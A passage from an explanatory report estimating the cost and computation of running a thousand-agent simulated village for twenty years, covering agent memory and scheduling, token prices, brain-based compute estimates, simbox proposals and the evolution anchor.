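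Shortening the agents' memory also saves money because they have less text to read. In two-person role-plays, Kuroki and colleagues found that an agent that remembered only its last three exchanges scored 4.07 for its relationship with the other person, while one with its full history (up to 16,000 tokens) scored 3.79. The agent with the shorter memory did slightly worse at achieving its goals, scoring 8.90 against 9.12. The agents differed in other ways too, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Still, a villager that remembers only three exchanges might get along well with others but forget its promises.

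### Making room for agents that are waiting

None of these savings reduces the memory needed on the chip. Each villager may have her own prefix cache and her own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts how the shared model behaves. In the *ScaleSim* tests (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold this data for about 125 agents. Data for the rest had to be kept in the computer's main memory or, in some set-ups, their caches were lost and the model had to read their text again.

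Fortunately, most agents are not using the model at any given moment. In the main tests, about a fifth were active at a time while the others walked, worked or slept. Ordinary software keeps the agents that called the model most recently, which is often the wrong choice, since someone who has just begun a long task won't need the model for a while. ScaleSim estimates how soon each agent will call the model again. For agents who move around a town and may bump into each other, it uses:

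time to next call = the smaller of (time left in the current activity, distance to the nearest likely encounter ÷ speed)

It removes the agents with the longest expected wait and loads those about to need the model, while other agents are still using the chip. This made simulations up to 1.74 times as fast as on a standard system. The largest gains came from simulations of news spreading through a social network and from AgentSociety, where the next agent to act is fairly easy to predict. When agents can interrupt each other, as in Smallville, simulations ran at most 1.31 times as fast.

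This saving doesn't affect how the agents behave, since a bad guess about who will speak next only wastes some time. The saving is modest because it doesn't speed up reading or writing once an agent's material is on the chip. As Pan and colleagues increased the population from 25 to 1,000, the time per step still grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

### What tokens cost

Providers charge for rented models by the token, and prices span two orders of magnitude. The table gives late-2026 prices in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's price lists and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cached price applies to text at the start of the input that the model has recently processed.

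| Model | Reading | Reading from cache | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

The trend in token prices depends on what is held constant. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that, for models of equal performance, the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the fall varied widely by task. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a fall of about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, but finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The 600-fold fall would mean halving about every eight months, so it is a poor guide to what will happen within either class.

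The price of a named product line can even rise. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the price of reading a million tokens with Anthropic's smallest model had risen from $0.25 to $0.80 to $1 over three generations. The newest version was also much better, performing about as well as a larger model that had been among the best available five months earlier, at a third of that model's price.

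In 2026, cheap models have become much cheaper, but the best models have not. Mid-year, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed its small model, GPT-5.4 mini, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs less than a seventh of that. Over the same period, the input price of OpenAI's top model doubled, from $5 for GPT-5.5 to $10 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth lower than Fable 5.1, which had cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

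The price customers pay per token has also fallen. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price American businesses on its platform paid per million tokens fell 41 percent in six months, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Part of the drop came from price cuts and part from customers switching to simpler models, so the average is a poor guide to the price of any particular model. OpenAI, for instance, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent.

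### Pricing one year in the village

To turn these prices into a bill for the village, one has to decide how its inhabitants use the model. The following assumptions describe fairly thrifty villagers:

- A thousand villagers each make 96 decisions a day for 365 days, including at night, with one call per decision. That is 35.04 million calls.
- Each call reads 4,000 tokens. The first 3,000 (rules, persona and long-term memories) are the same as in the villager's previous call, and 1,000 are new.
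- Each call writes 200 tokens, including any private reasoning that the provider charges for.
- The provider charges its standard rates. There are no failed calls, and ordinary code runs the environment at negligible cost.
- With caching, the model always finds the 3,000 repeated tokens in the cache, and the small extra charge for putting them there is ignored.

Over the year, the model reads 140 billion tokens and writes 7 billion. The first two rows below use these assumptions, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

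| Version of the village | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $17,500 | $1.40 million |
| With caching | $8,100 | $582,000 |
| With caching, 270 decisions a day | $22,700 | $1.64 million |
| With caching, 2,000 tokens written per call | $39,600 | $3.10 million |

The third row uses the pace of the two Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed world. The fourth gives each villager a few paragraphs of reasoning before each action, which raises the cost about fivefold, so reasoning costs more than a long persona. At the average price on Ramp's platform, 147 billion tokens would cost about $100,000, which is between the costs for the two models.

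With caching, the basic version costs about two cents per villager per day with Luna, the cheap model, and $1.59 with Fable, the leading one. Smallville cost thousands of dollars for 25 agents over two days, or at least $20 per agent per day, though its agents may have called their model more often. Running the basic village for twenty years would cost about $160,000 with Luna and $11.6 million with Fable, if the amount villagers read doesn't grow as their history accumulates.

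The budget depends on a harness that can pick out a few thousand useful tokens from all of a villager's memories. By the end of the first year, each villager has written 7 million tokens. If she reread all of it before every decision, and if a model could accept that much text, the reading alone would cost about $25 million in the first year with Fable, even at the cached price.

In 2025, Anthropic offered a 50% discount on *Claude 4.5 Haiku* to customers who sent requests in batches and waited for the answers. This discount is impractical for a simulated village, because each round depends on the one before and the delays add up. If each round took even an hour, a simulated year would take four real years. Anthropic also offers a faster mode of Fable 5.2, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

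Whether a cheap model is good enough depends on what the agents have to decide. Karten and colleagues tested three models in their tax simulation, where agents choose working hours and tax rates. Llama 3.1 8B reached 90 percent of the best possible social welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.84 percent, and GPT-4o, a more advanced model, did only slightly better at 98.20 percent. Managing every part of an agent's life is harder, and two of the cheaper models in Emergence World could not keep their populations alive for fifteen days.

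An owner could use Luna for routine decisions and Fable for important ones. If one call in twenty went to Fable, the basic year would cost about $37,000. But a villager's character could change whenever the harness switches models, because different models make very different choices when given the same persona.

The other option is to wait for prices to fall. The Fable village costs about 72 times as much as the Luna village. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, as in Epoch AI's comparison, then in a little under four years villagers as capable as Fable 5.2 would cost what Luna's cost now. If it falls only as fast as it has for Du's middle class of models, the same drop would take almost ten years. Neither trend helps someone who always needs the best model of the day, for example to test how the newest AI systems behave in a society, because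 the price of the best model has moved up and down without a clear trend. And if even the best model falls short of human level, forecasters can't use current prices to tell what a better one would cost to run, so they turn to estimates based on the brain.

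## Theoretical estimates for running human-level agents

The human brain is the obvious reference for estimating how much compute an advanced agent needs, because it runs one human-level agent on about 20 watts. The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for which he consulted more than 30 experts.

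A brain-based estimate gives an amount of compute that should be enough for human-level performance with the right software, though the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares this to having seen only one bridge, which contains 100,000 bricks. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. The right software could also be very hard to create.

### Counting the brain's signals

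The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses, of which there are between 10^14 and 10^15. The method Carlsmith trusts most, which he explains in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), counts the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and allows some arithmetic for each one:

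FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

He thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. One FLOP per spike covers a simple model of the spike's effect on the next neuron, and 100 FLOP allows for complications. The low estimate is therefore 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high estimate is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He is less sure about learning, but thinks the compute it requires plausibly falls within the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals, including slower chemical ones, add much to the total. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21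 FLOP/s.

The upper end of Bostrom's range, also 10^17, comes from a similar calculation he made in 1998. Carlsmith notes that Bostrom assumed signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, which is at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate. Most published estimates of this type differ because they assume different firing rates and numbers of synapses. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because they share the same basic method and an error in it would make them all wrong.

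A second method starts with a part of the brain that computers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one scales up by weight, number of neurons or something else, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, and the retina does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately suggest 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith takes this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because those networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

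All these figures are for matching what a brain can do, and copying how it works could take much more compute. Most attendees at a workshop on brain emulation thought a faithful copy would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes, at about 10^18 FLOP/s, and the chemistry inside cells, at about 10^25 FLOP/s. Those numbers are the relevant ones if the village is meant to contain copies of particular people, or if consciousness depends on such details.

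### Could a gaming PC do it?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an agent as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate assumes that researchers have widely known how to build such an agent for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

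Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but chooses lower values. He thinks 10^14 is a better estimate of the number of synapses than 10^15, and that one FLOP per spike is enough. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the card's 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes regards even this as very conservative, because it assumes that the computer imitates neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes vastly longer. Similarly, the Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, and rough imitations of it worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz machine. If researchers understood the brain's methods, they could program those directly. Byrnes guesses that this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, though he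 doesn't justify the number in detail.

His argument about memory is bolder. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he originally thought it stored no more than 10 gigabytes of incompressible information. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. He estimated that this knowledge takes up 10^10 bits, then multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex.

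In 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed out that Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to track many possibilities that turn out to be wrong. He kept his headline probabilities, although 100 gigabytes would not fit in the graphics card's own memory.

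### What language models suggest

Carlsmith had in mind tasks such as solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week, and earning a perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. Leading language models now do work of this kind, so their computing needs are a useful check on estimates based on the brain.

The model that ran Agentopia has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them per token. At two FLOP per parameter used, that is about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish such details, but even a model that used a trillion parameters per token and generated 100 tokens a second would need only 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure.

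Average compute is lower still, because a villager doesn't use the model between decisions. With the light usage assumed earlier for pricing (a decision every 15 minutes, with 4,000 tokens read and 200 written each time), a villager running on Agentopia's model would average about 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s without caching. Brain-based estimates would be thousands of times too high for such a village.

The evidence on memory is less favourable to Byrnes. At one byte per parameter, Agentopia's model needs 397 gigabytes, about the capacity of five 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Luo's 8-billion-parameter model ran on a consumer graphics card, but its agents repeated themselves and often failed to respond. But Byrnes was writing about an algorithm nobody had invented yet. He expected that an agent as capable as von Neumann would require important new ideas, though he thought a large language model with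 a few additions might pass easier tests of human-level ability.

We also can't infer from language models how much compute a villager needs to keep learning for twenty years. A brain changes its synapses as it learns, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed and the software around the model keeps notes. The low estimates hold if notes are an adequate substitute, but if each villager has to change her own parameters as she learns, she will need more computation and memory.

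### A thousand agents for twenty years

The village contains about 6 × 10^11 agent-seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per agent, running the agents would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is close to the compute used to train a single leading model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest training run of known size. Parekh (2026), *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 calculations for GPT-6 Astra. The last column of the table compares the village's compute with that estimate, rounded to 10^27.

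| FLOP/s per villager | Where the figure comes from | Total for the village | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^11 | Agentopia's model, one decision every 15 minutes | 10^23 | 0.0001 |
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10^24 | 0.006 |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 6 × 10^25 | 0.06 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 6 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10^28 | 60 |
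| 10^21 | Level Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be exceeded | 6 × 10^32 | 600,000 |

In most of these rows, a company that can train a leading model could also afford the compute for the village. At the high end of Carlsmith's main range, the village is out of reach for now, although Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last row is the only one in which the village would stay out of reach of any company for a long time.

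The hardware is also affordable if the simulation can run in real time. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten chips per villager would have run the village in real time and cost $100 million in total, before electricity and the rest of the data centre. Finishing the 20-year simulation in one year would take twenty times as many chips, and would work only if each villager's thinking could run twenty times as fast.

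Bostrom's simulation of all human history is far larger, covering 5 trillion years of human experience compared with 20,000 in the village. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, it would take about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, or 150 million times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Bostrom imagined running it on a future computer with the mass of a planet, which would perform 10^42 operations a second and could simulate all of human history in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. His argument requires only that such machines will exist one day, so it doesn't help estimate when a simulated village will become feasible.

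### Eight agents or eight hundred

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but he warns that memory and data transfer are often the real obstacles. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Chip buyers face a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index it published in November 2026 compares chips for running AI models by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

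In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) expects that 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run a simbox of 100 to 1,000 human-level agents in real time or faster, but only if the agents share the great majority of their skills, concepts and memories.

He assumes that each agent needs about 10^16 operations per second and 10 terabytes of weights (parameters), which allows about one bit per synapse. Each agent also needs 10 to 100 gigabytes of memory for its current mental activity, which it can't share with other agents. A 2022 graphics chip could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second. A thousand such chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, provide up to 10^18 operations per second and 80 terabytes of memory.

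When all the agents share one set of weights, the number that can run in real time is the smaller of two limits:

- calculation: 10^18 ÷ 10^16 = 100 agents
- memory: (80 terabytes − 10 terabytes of shared weights) ÷ memory per agent = 700 to 7,000 agents

If the agents share nothing, each one needs its own 10 terabytes:

| Arrangement | Limit from calculation | Limit from memory | Agents that can run |
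|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, 10 GB per agent | 100 | 7,000 | 100 |
| Shared weights, 100 GB per agent | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| Separate weights | 100 | About 8 | About 8 |

So calculation sets the limit for agents that share their knowledge, and memory sets it for agents that don't. In the last row, more than 90 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Cannell's upper figure of 1,000 agents requires either faster chips or less demanding agents. If each agent needs only Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, there is enough computing power for 1,000 of them. But if each agent's mental activity takes up 100 gigabytes, only 700 would fit in memory.

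Sharing weights also helps because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch data. In Cannell's example, a chip can perform about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it wastes most of its capacity unless it uses each weight many times after fetching it. It can do this when a hundred agents need the same weight at once. One shared copy spread over 1,000 chips takes up 10 gigabytes on each, which a chip can read 100 times a second at 10^12 bytes per second. An agent with its own weights fills the memory of 125 chips, which can read through them only about 12 times a second. Cannell uses 100 cycles a second as the brain's equivalent speed, so agents with their own weights could also run slower than the brain, unless they can skip most of their weights on each cycle.

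The agents can differ from one another. With 100 agents, the 70 terabytes left after storing the shared weights come to 700 gigabytes each. Current activity takes up to 100 gigabytes of that, which leaves each agent at least 600 gigabytes for private weights, or about 6 percent of the size of the shared set. With 1,000 agents, each agent's private weights come to at most 0.6 percent. It is hard to judge whether that is enough for a distinct person. Most adults in a village know the same language, tools and many of the same stories, and Cannell argues that a computer could store such common knowledge once. He also warns that too much compression would turn the population into a hive mind.

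Cannell's figures imply that the full village of a thousand needs 10,000 chips for the calculation if the villagers share their weights. If every villager has a completely separate mind, storing those minds takes about 126,000 chips. Raising individuals instead of copies therefore requires more than ten times as many chips, even though the total number of operations is the same.

If an agent's knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes now believes, and its current activity takes another 10, then 1,000 chips can hold more than 700 separate agents instead of eight. By Byrnes's account, Cannell objected that compressing memories so tightly would increase the computation needed to use them, and doubted that people could know less than a language model while being more capable. Byrnes answers that people outperform AI mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which has little to do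 with how much they have stored. He may well be right about stored knowledge, but 100 gigabytes is probably too little for villagers who spend twenty years learning, because they also need the spare capacity that he overlooked at first.

### What the surroundings cost

Cannell claims that the environment takes little computation compared with the agents in it. A rough check is to assume that every villager has a private copy of the game Minecraft. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* adds the speeds of Minecraft's recommended processor and graphics card to get about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, each villager's world needs 1/2,000 as much computation as the villager's mind. This is probably an overestimate, since much of Minecraft's computation draws pictures for the player and many players can share one world.

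Simulating a very detailed physical world may still take much less compute than running the agents in it. In criticising an estimate of the compute needed to evolve intelligence, Sempere mentions a supercomputer built for weather and climate modelling that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is 6 percent of the 10^18 FLOP/s needed to run a thousand brain-like villagers.

But Cannell's claim depends on minds needing a lot of compute. The villager that averages 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s uses about a third as much compute as its copy of Minecraft. Most language-model worlds avoid this computation by describing the surroundings in a few lines of text. As minds need less compute, anyone running a village has more reason to track how much its environment uses.

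Cannell would reduce the computation needed for the environment with observer-driven simulation, a technique common in video games. As in Bostrom's scheme, the program fills in detail only where somebody is looking. If nobody is in the forest, the program can record that it is autumn there and place the leaves only when a villager walks in. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of observers and hardly at all on the size of the map.

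He expects neural networks to eventually do much of this work by learning to predict how any piece of the world will look and change. Such networks, called learned world models, now exist. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. But its scenes held together for only minutes, and the company listed interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem.

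DeepMind's announcement gave no figure for the compute Genie 3 uses, but a world model could add a lot to the compute a simulated village needs. If generating one villager's view kept a single 10^15-FLOP/s chip fully busy, the view would take as much compute as the villager's mind by Carlsmith's central estimate, and thousands of times as much as a villager run on a language model with little compute. When one villager moves a cup, her neighbour must also see it in the new place, so the program needs a shared record of the world as well as a convincing picture for each villager. Conventional game code can do this with little compute, and would probably be a better choice for a village that needs to run for twenty years.

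### Villagers who have read nothing

The calculations so far assume that the agents already exist. Cannell wants his agents to be born in the simulated world and to know only what they learn there. This rules out existing models, which were trained on modern text, so the estimates must also include training new agents.

If the agents learn as efficiently as people, training them takes a modest amount of compute. Cannell puts 30 years of human learning at about 10^25 operations, based on his figure of 10^16 operations per second. A year of childhood takes as much compute to simulate as a year of adulthood, so raising a village of a thousand people to the age of 20 before a twenty-year run about doubles the compute needed.

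Present AI systems learn far less efficiently than humans. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text equivalent to 5,000 years of human experience. Byrnes compares the compute needed to raise an agent with the compute needed to run it for a year. The ratio is about 20 for a 20-year-old engineer, while the AI commentator Holden Karnofsky has suggested several hundred million for AI systems. At 10^15 FLOP/s, raising one agent would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP with a ratio of 20, and about 10^31 FLOP with a ratio of 300 million, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows where a future learning method would fall between these ratios, so the compute needed to raise agents is much more uncertain than the compute needed to run the village afterwards.

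Copying an agent that has already been raised avoids most of this computation. To save time, Cannell suggests running 100 copies of each agent in 100 separate worlds and pooling what they learn. Twenty years of experience would take about ten weeks, although the total number of operations would stay the same. The agents would seem to one another to learn almost 100 times too fast.

Children also learn from what earlier people worked out, and compute can't easily replace that. Cannell would have human writers and language models invent the world's history, beliefs and magic, perhaps with human players to guide the first agents. This takes little compute, but part of the culture then comes from outside the simulation. If simulated ancestors have to create the culture themselves, their lives must be simulated too, and enough generations of them would bring the total compute closer to Bostrom's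 figure than to that of a training run.

### How rich is rich enough?

The reviewer's biggest concern about simboxes in *Blog post review*, a response to Cannell on the blog Bayesian Investor, is whether enough compute will be available for a sufficiently realistic environment. The reviewer accepts that observer-driven simulation saves work on scenery, but thinks a realistic test also needs enough other people. A small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy. Finding out how an agent treats outsiders takes a larger population, and a world in which major religions could develop might need more people than the available compute could simulate.

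Observer-driven simulation still has to include the observers, so the compute it needs grows with their number. If a researcher needs 100,000 villagers instead of 1,000, the total at Carlsmith's central figure rises from 6 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Cannell responds that large populations are fairly easy to fake, because the world's own software could play the minor characters and only a few people would have full minds. The reviewer likewise expects most inhabitants to be less capable than humans but more capable than today's game characters. Bostrom considered similar "shadow-people" and thought it unclear how much less compute they would need. A shopkeeper who only sells bread is easy to fake, but one who remembers a customer's insult for ten years and turns the neighbours against him needs most of a full villager's abilities.

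Cannell and the reviewer also disagree about how many simulations a project would need. Cannell argues that developers will run many experiments in simulated worlds anyway, so a simbox ideally adds only one training run. The reviewer suspects that finding the right instincts by trial and error would take a great many simulated worlds, possibly too many to pay for. At 6 × 10^26 FLOP each, a thousand attempts at the village would use as much compute as training GPT-6 Astra 600 times.

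A commenter on the review thinks the argument about compute misses the main difficulty, because running a community of human-like minds is a very small challenge compared with creating them. The estimates in this field support that view to some extent, since most of them suggest that hardware large companies already own could run a village of such minds. A researcher who can't design human-like minds could try to evolve them instead, but would then need the compute to simulate all the generations that came before the first human-like mind.

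## Theoretical estimates for evolving intelligence

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so forecasters can use the amount of computation it took to estimate what evolving AI agents would require. The best-known estimate is 10^41 FLOP, which *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) calls the evolution anchor. It covers all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared.

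### A billion years of worms

Cotra's derivation, which *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes in full, multiplies three numbers:

evolution anchor = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at any moment × FLOP/s per animal

Nearly all animals have neurons, which suggests that nervous systems date from about the time animals split off from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is 10^16 seconds, to the nearest order of magnitude. Cotra based the number of animals on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive today. She took the middle value, 10^21, and assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is 10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^41 FLOP.

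Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode because tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, whereas for almost all of the period there were far fewer people than today, or none. Even seven billion people, at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the worms' 10^25.

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, not simulated worlds. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution, specifically enough to make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. The estimates she trusted most had medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. She gave the evolution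 anchor a weight of 10 percent and treated it as a cautious upper estimate, since it assumes that AI researchers search for intelligent designs no more efficiently than natural selection did. Even so, Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that an effort on this scale would probably become affordable this century if AI kept growing and improving at the rates Cotra estimated.

The timeline in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast has not held up well, although much of its reasoning has. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra had brought her own estimate forward to 2040. Her biggest mistake was to expect better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. A later version of the model with corrected growth rates gives about 2030 for human-level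 AI.

None of this changes the estimate of how much computation evolution used, but it does suggest that the anchor is a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, about as much computation as Cotra attributes to nematodes over 100 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, make a similar comparison with the older GPT-4 and find it hard to take numbers this large seriously. But language models learned from human writing, which someone evolving villagers from nothing would not use. The anchor is therefore more relevant to the village than it was to Cotra's own forecast.

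### A world for the worms

The anchor covers only neurons. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what happens around an animal, so a simulation has to compute the surroundings too. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Sempere doesn't claim to know how large the error is. In a discussion of the post, Misha Yagudin suggested that leaving out the environment is within the estimate's margin of error if the environment adds 10 percent to the compute, a mistake if it multiplies the compute by ten, and a disaster if it multiplies it by 10^10.

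Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would need, but stopped after about 20 hours because they could find no reliable way to determine how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. They did calculate that running the recommended hardware for Minecraft throughout evolution would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that running a supercomputer that models the atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP. However, each figure is for a single copy of the program, shared among 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, which falls between a mistake and a disaster on Yagudin's scale.

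Commenters on Sempere's post thought a world needing much less compute would be enough. One set aside 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, less than half of what the neurons use, and spread it over the Earth's surface. Each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, more than Minecraft's recommended hardware provides, and neglecting empty areas would save more compute. Sempere replied that things would have to move between squares, and he worried about keeping the world consistent.

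Another commenter suggested that rerunning evolution might look more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That may be right for evolving a mathematician, but villagers have to recognise cheats, comfort friends and bring up children, and it is hard to see how they would evolve those abilities without a world full of other agents. Judging by the Harvard foragers, having other agents around may not be enough, though the foragers' tiny networks may have been the obstacle.

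Jennifer Lin, whose criticisms Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, doubts that building the environment would delay the project, but she thinks running it could take a significant share of the compute. She also points out that the simulation needs bodies to connect the brains to the world, and a range of possible brain designs for evolution to search. If that range leaves out the right design, more compute won't help evolution find it. Nobody knows how to specify a range as wide as nature's. Most neural networks, for example, don't change their structure the way a brain can during an animal's life.

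### How wasteful was nature?

Eight years before Cotra, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. The compute per neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, a realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million, and finer models take thousands of times more. Even with the simple model, simulating 10^16 seconds of evolution would take 10^44 FLOP. This is a thousand times Cotra's estimate because it assumes about 30 times as many neurons as in Cotra's worms, which have roughly 300 each, and about 30 times as much compute per neuron.

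Matching nature neuron for neuron would be an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because evolution was not directed toward it. Intelligence can increase an animal's energy needs and delay its maturity, and an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of evolution has been a contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid this waste, give simulated creatures gradually harder intelligence tests, and judge each creature without simulating its whole life.

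Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they have no basis for saying how many. They mention 5, 10 and 25 as possibilities. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's 10^41 FLOP down to 10^16, about twice the rough estimate given earlier for one of the largest Harvard runs. That run produced only foragers without memory, so its design fell far short of such a reduction.

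Time is a further obstacle, because the generations have to run in order. Simulating 10^16 seconds in ten years would require running the world about 30 million times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom consider letting the evolving creatures control robots, so that the physical world provides a realistic environment without any computation. But nobody can speed up the physical world, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years.

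### From sunlight to FLOP

Other critics have tried to estimate what it would take to reproduce the whole process, including everything outside the neurons. The highest figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's review is 10^60 FLOP, from a blogger called Meandering Moose who proposed simulating evolution at the level of molecules:

10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP

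Ahuja and Schmidt think simulating an atom for a second would take far more than one FLOP, and they call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. However, many of the atoms probably had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence. A simulation at this level of detail is infeasible, but there is no good reason to think that evolving a villager requires one.

Ege Erdil reached a lower figure, 10^45 FLOP, by starting from energy. Computing takes energy, so the energy reaching the Earth limits how much computing evolution can have done. His calculation goes as follows:

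- The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
- A result in physics called Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which rises with temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy would therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
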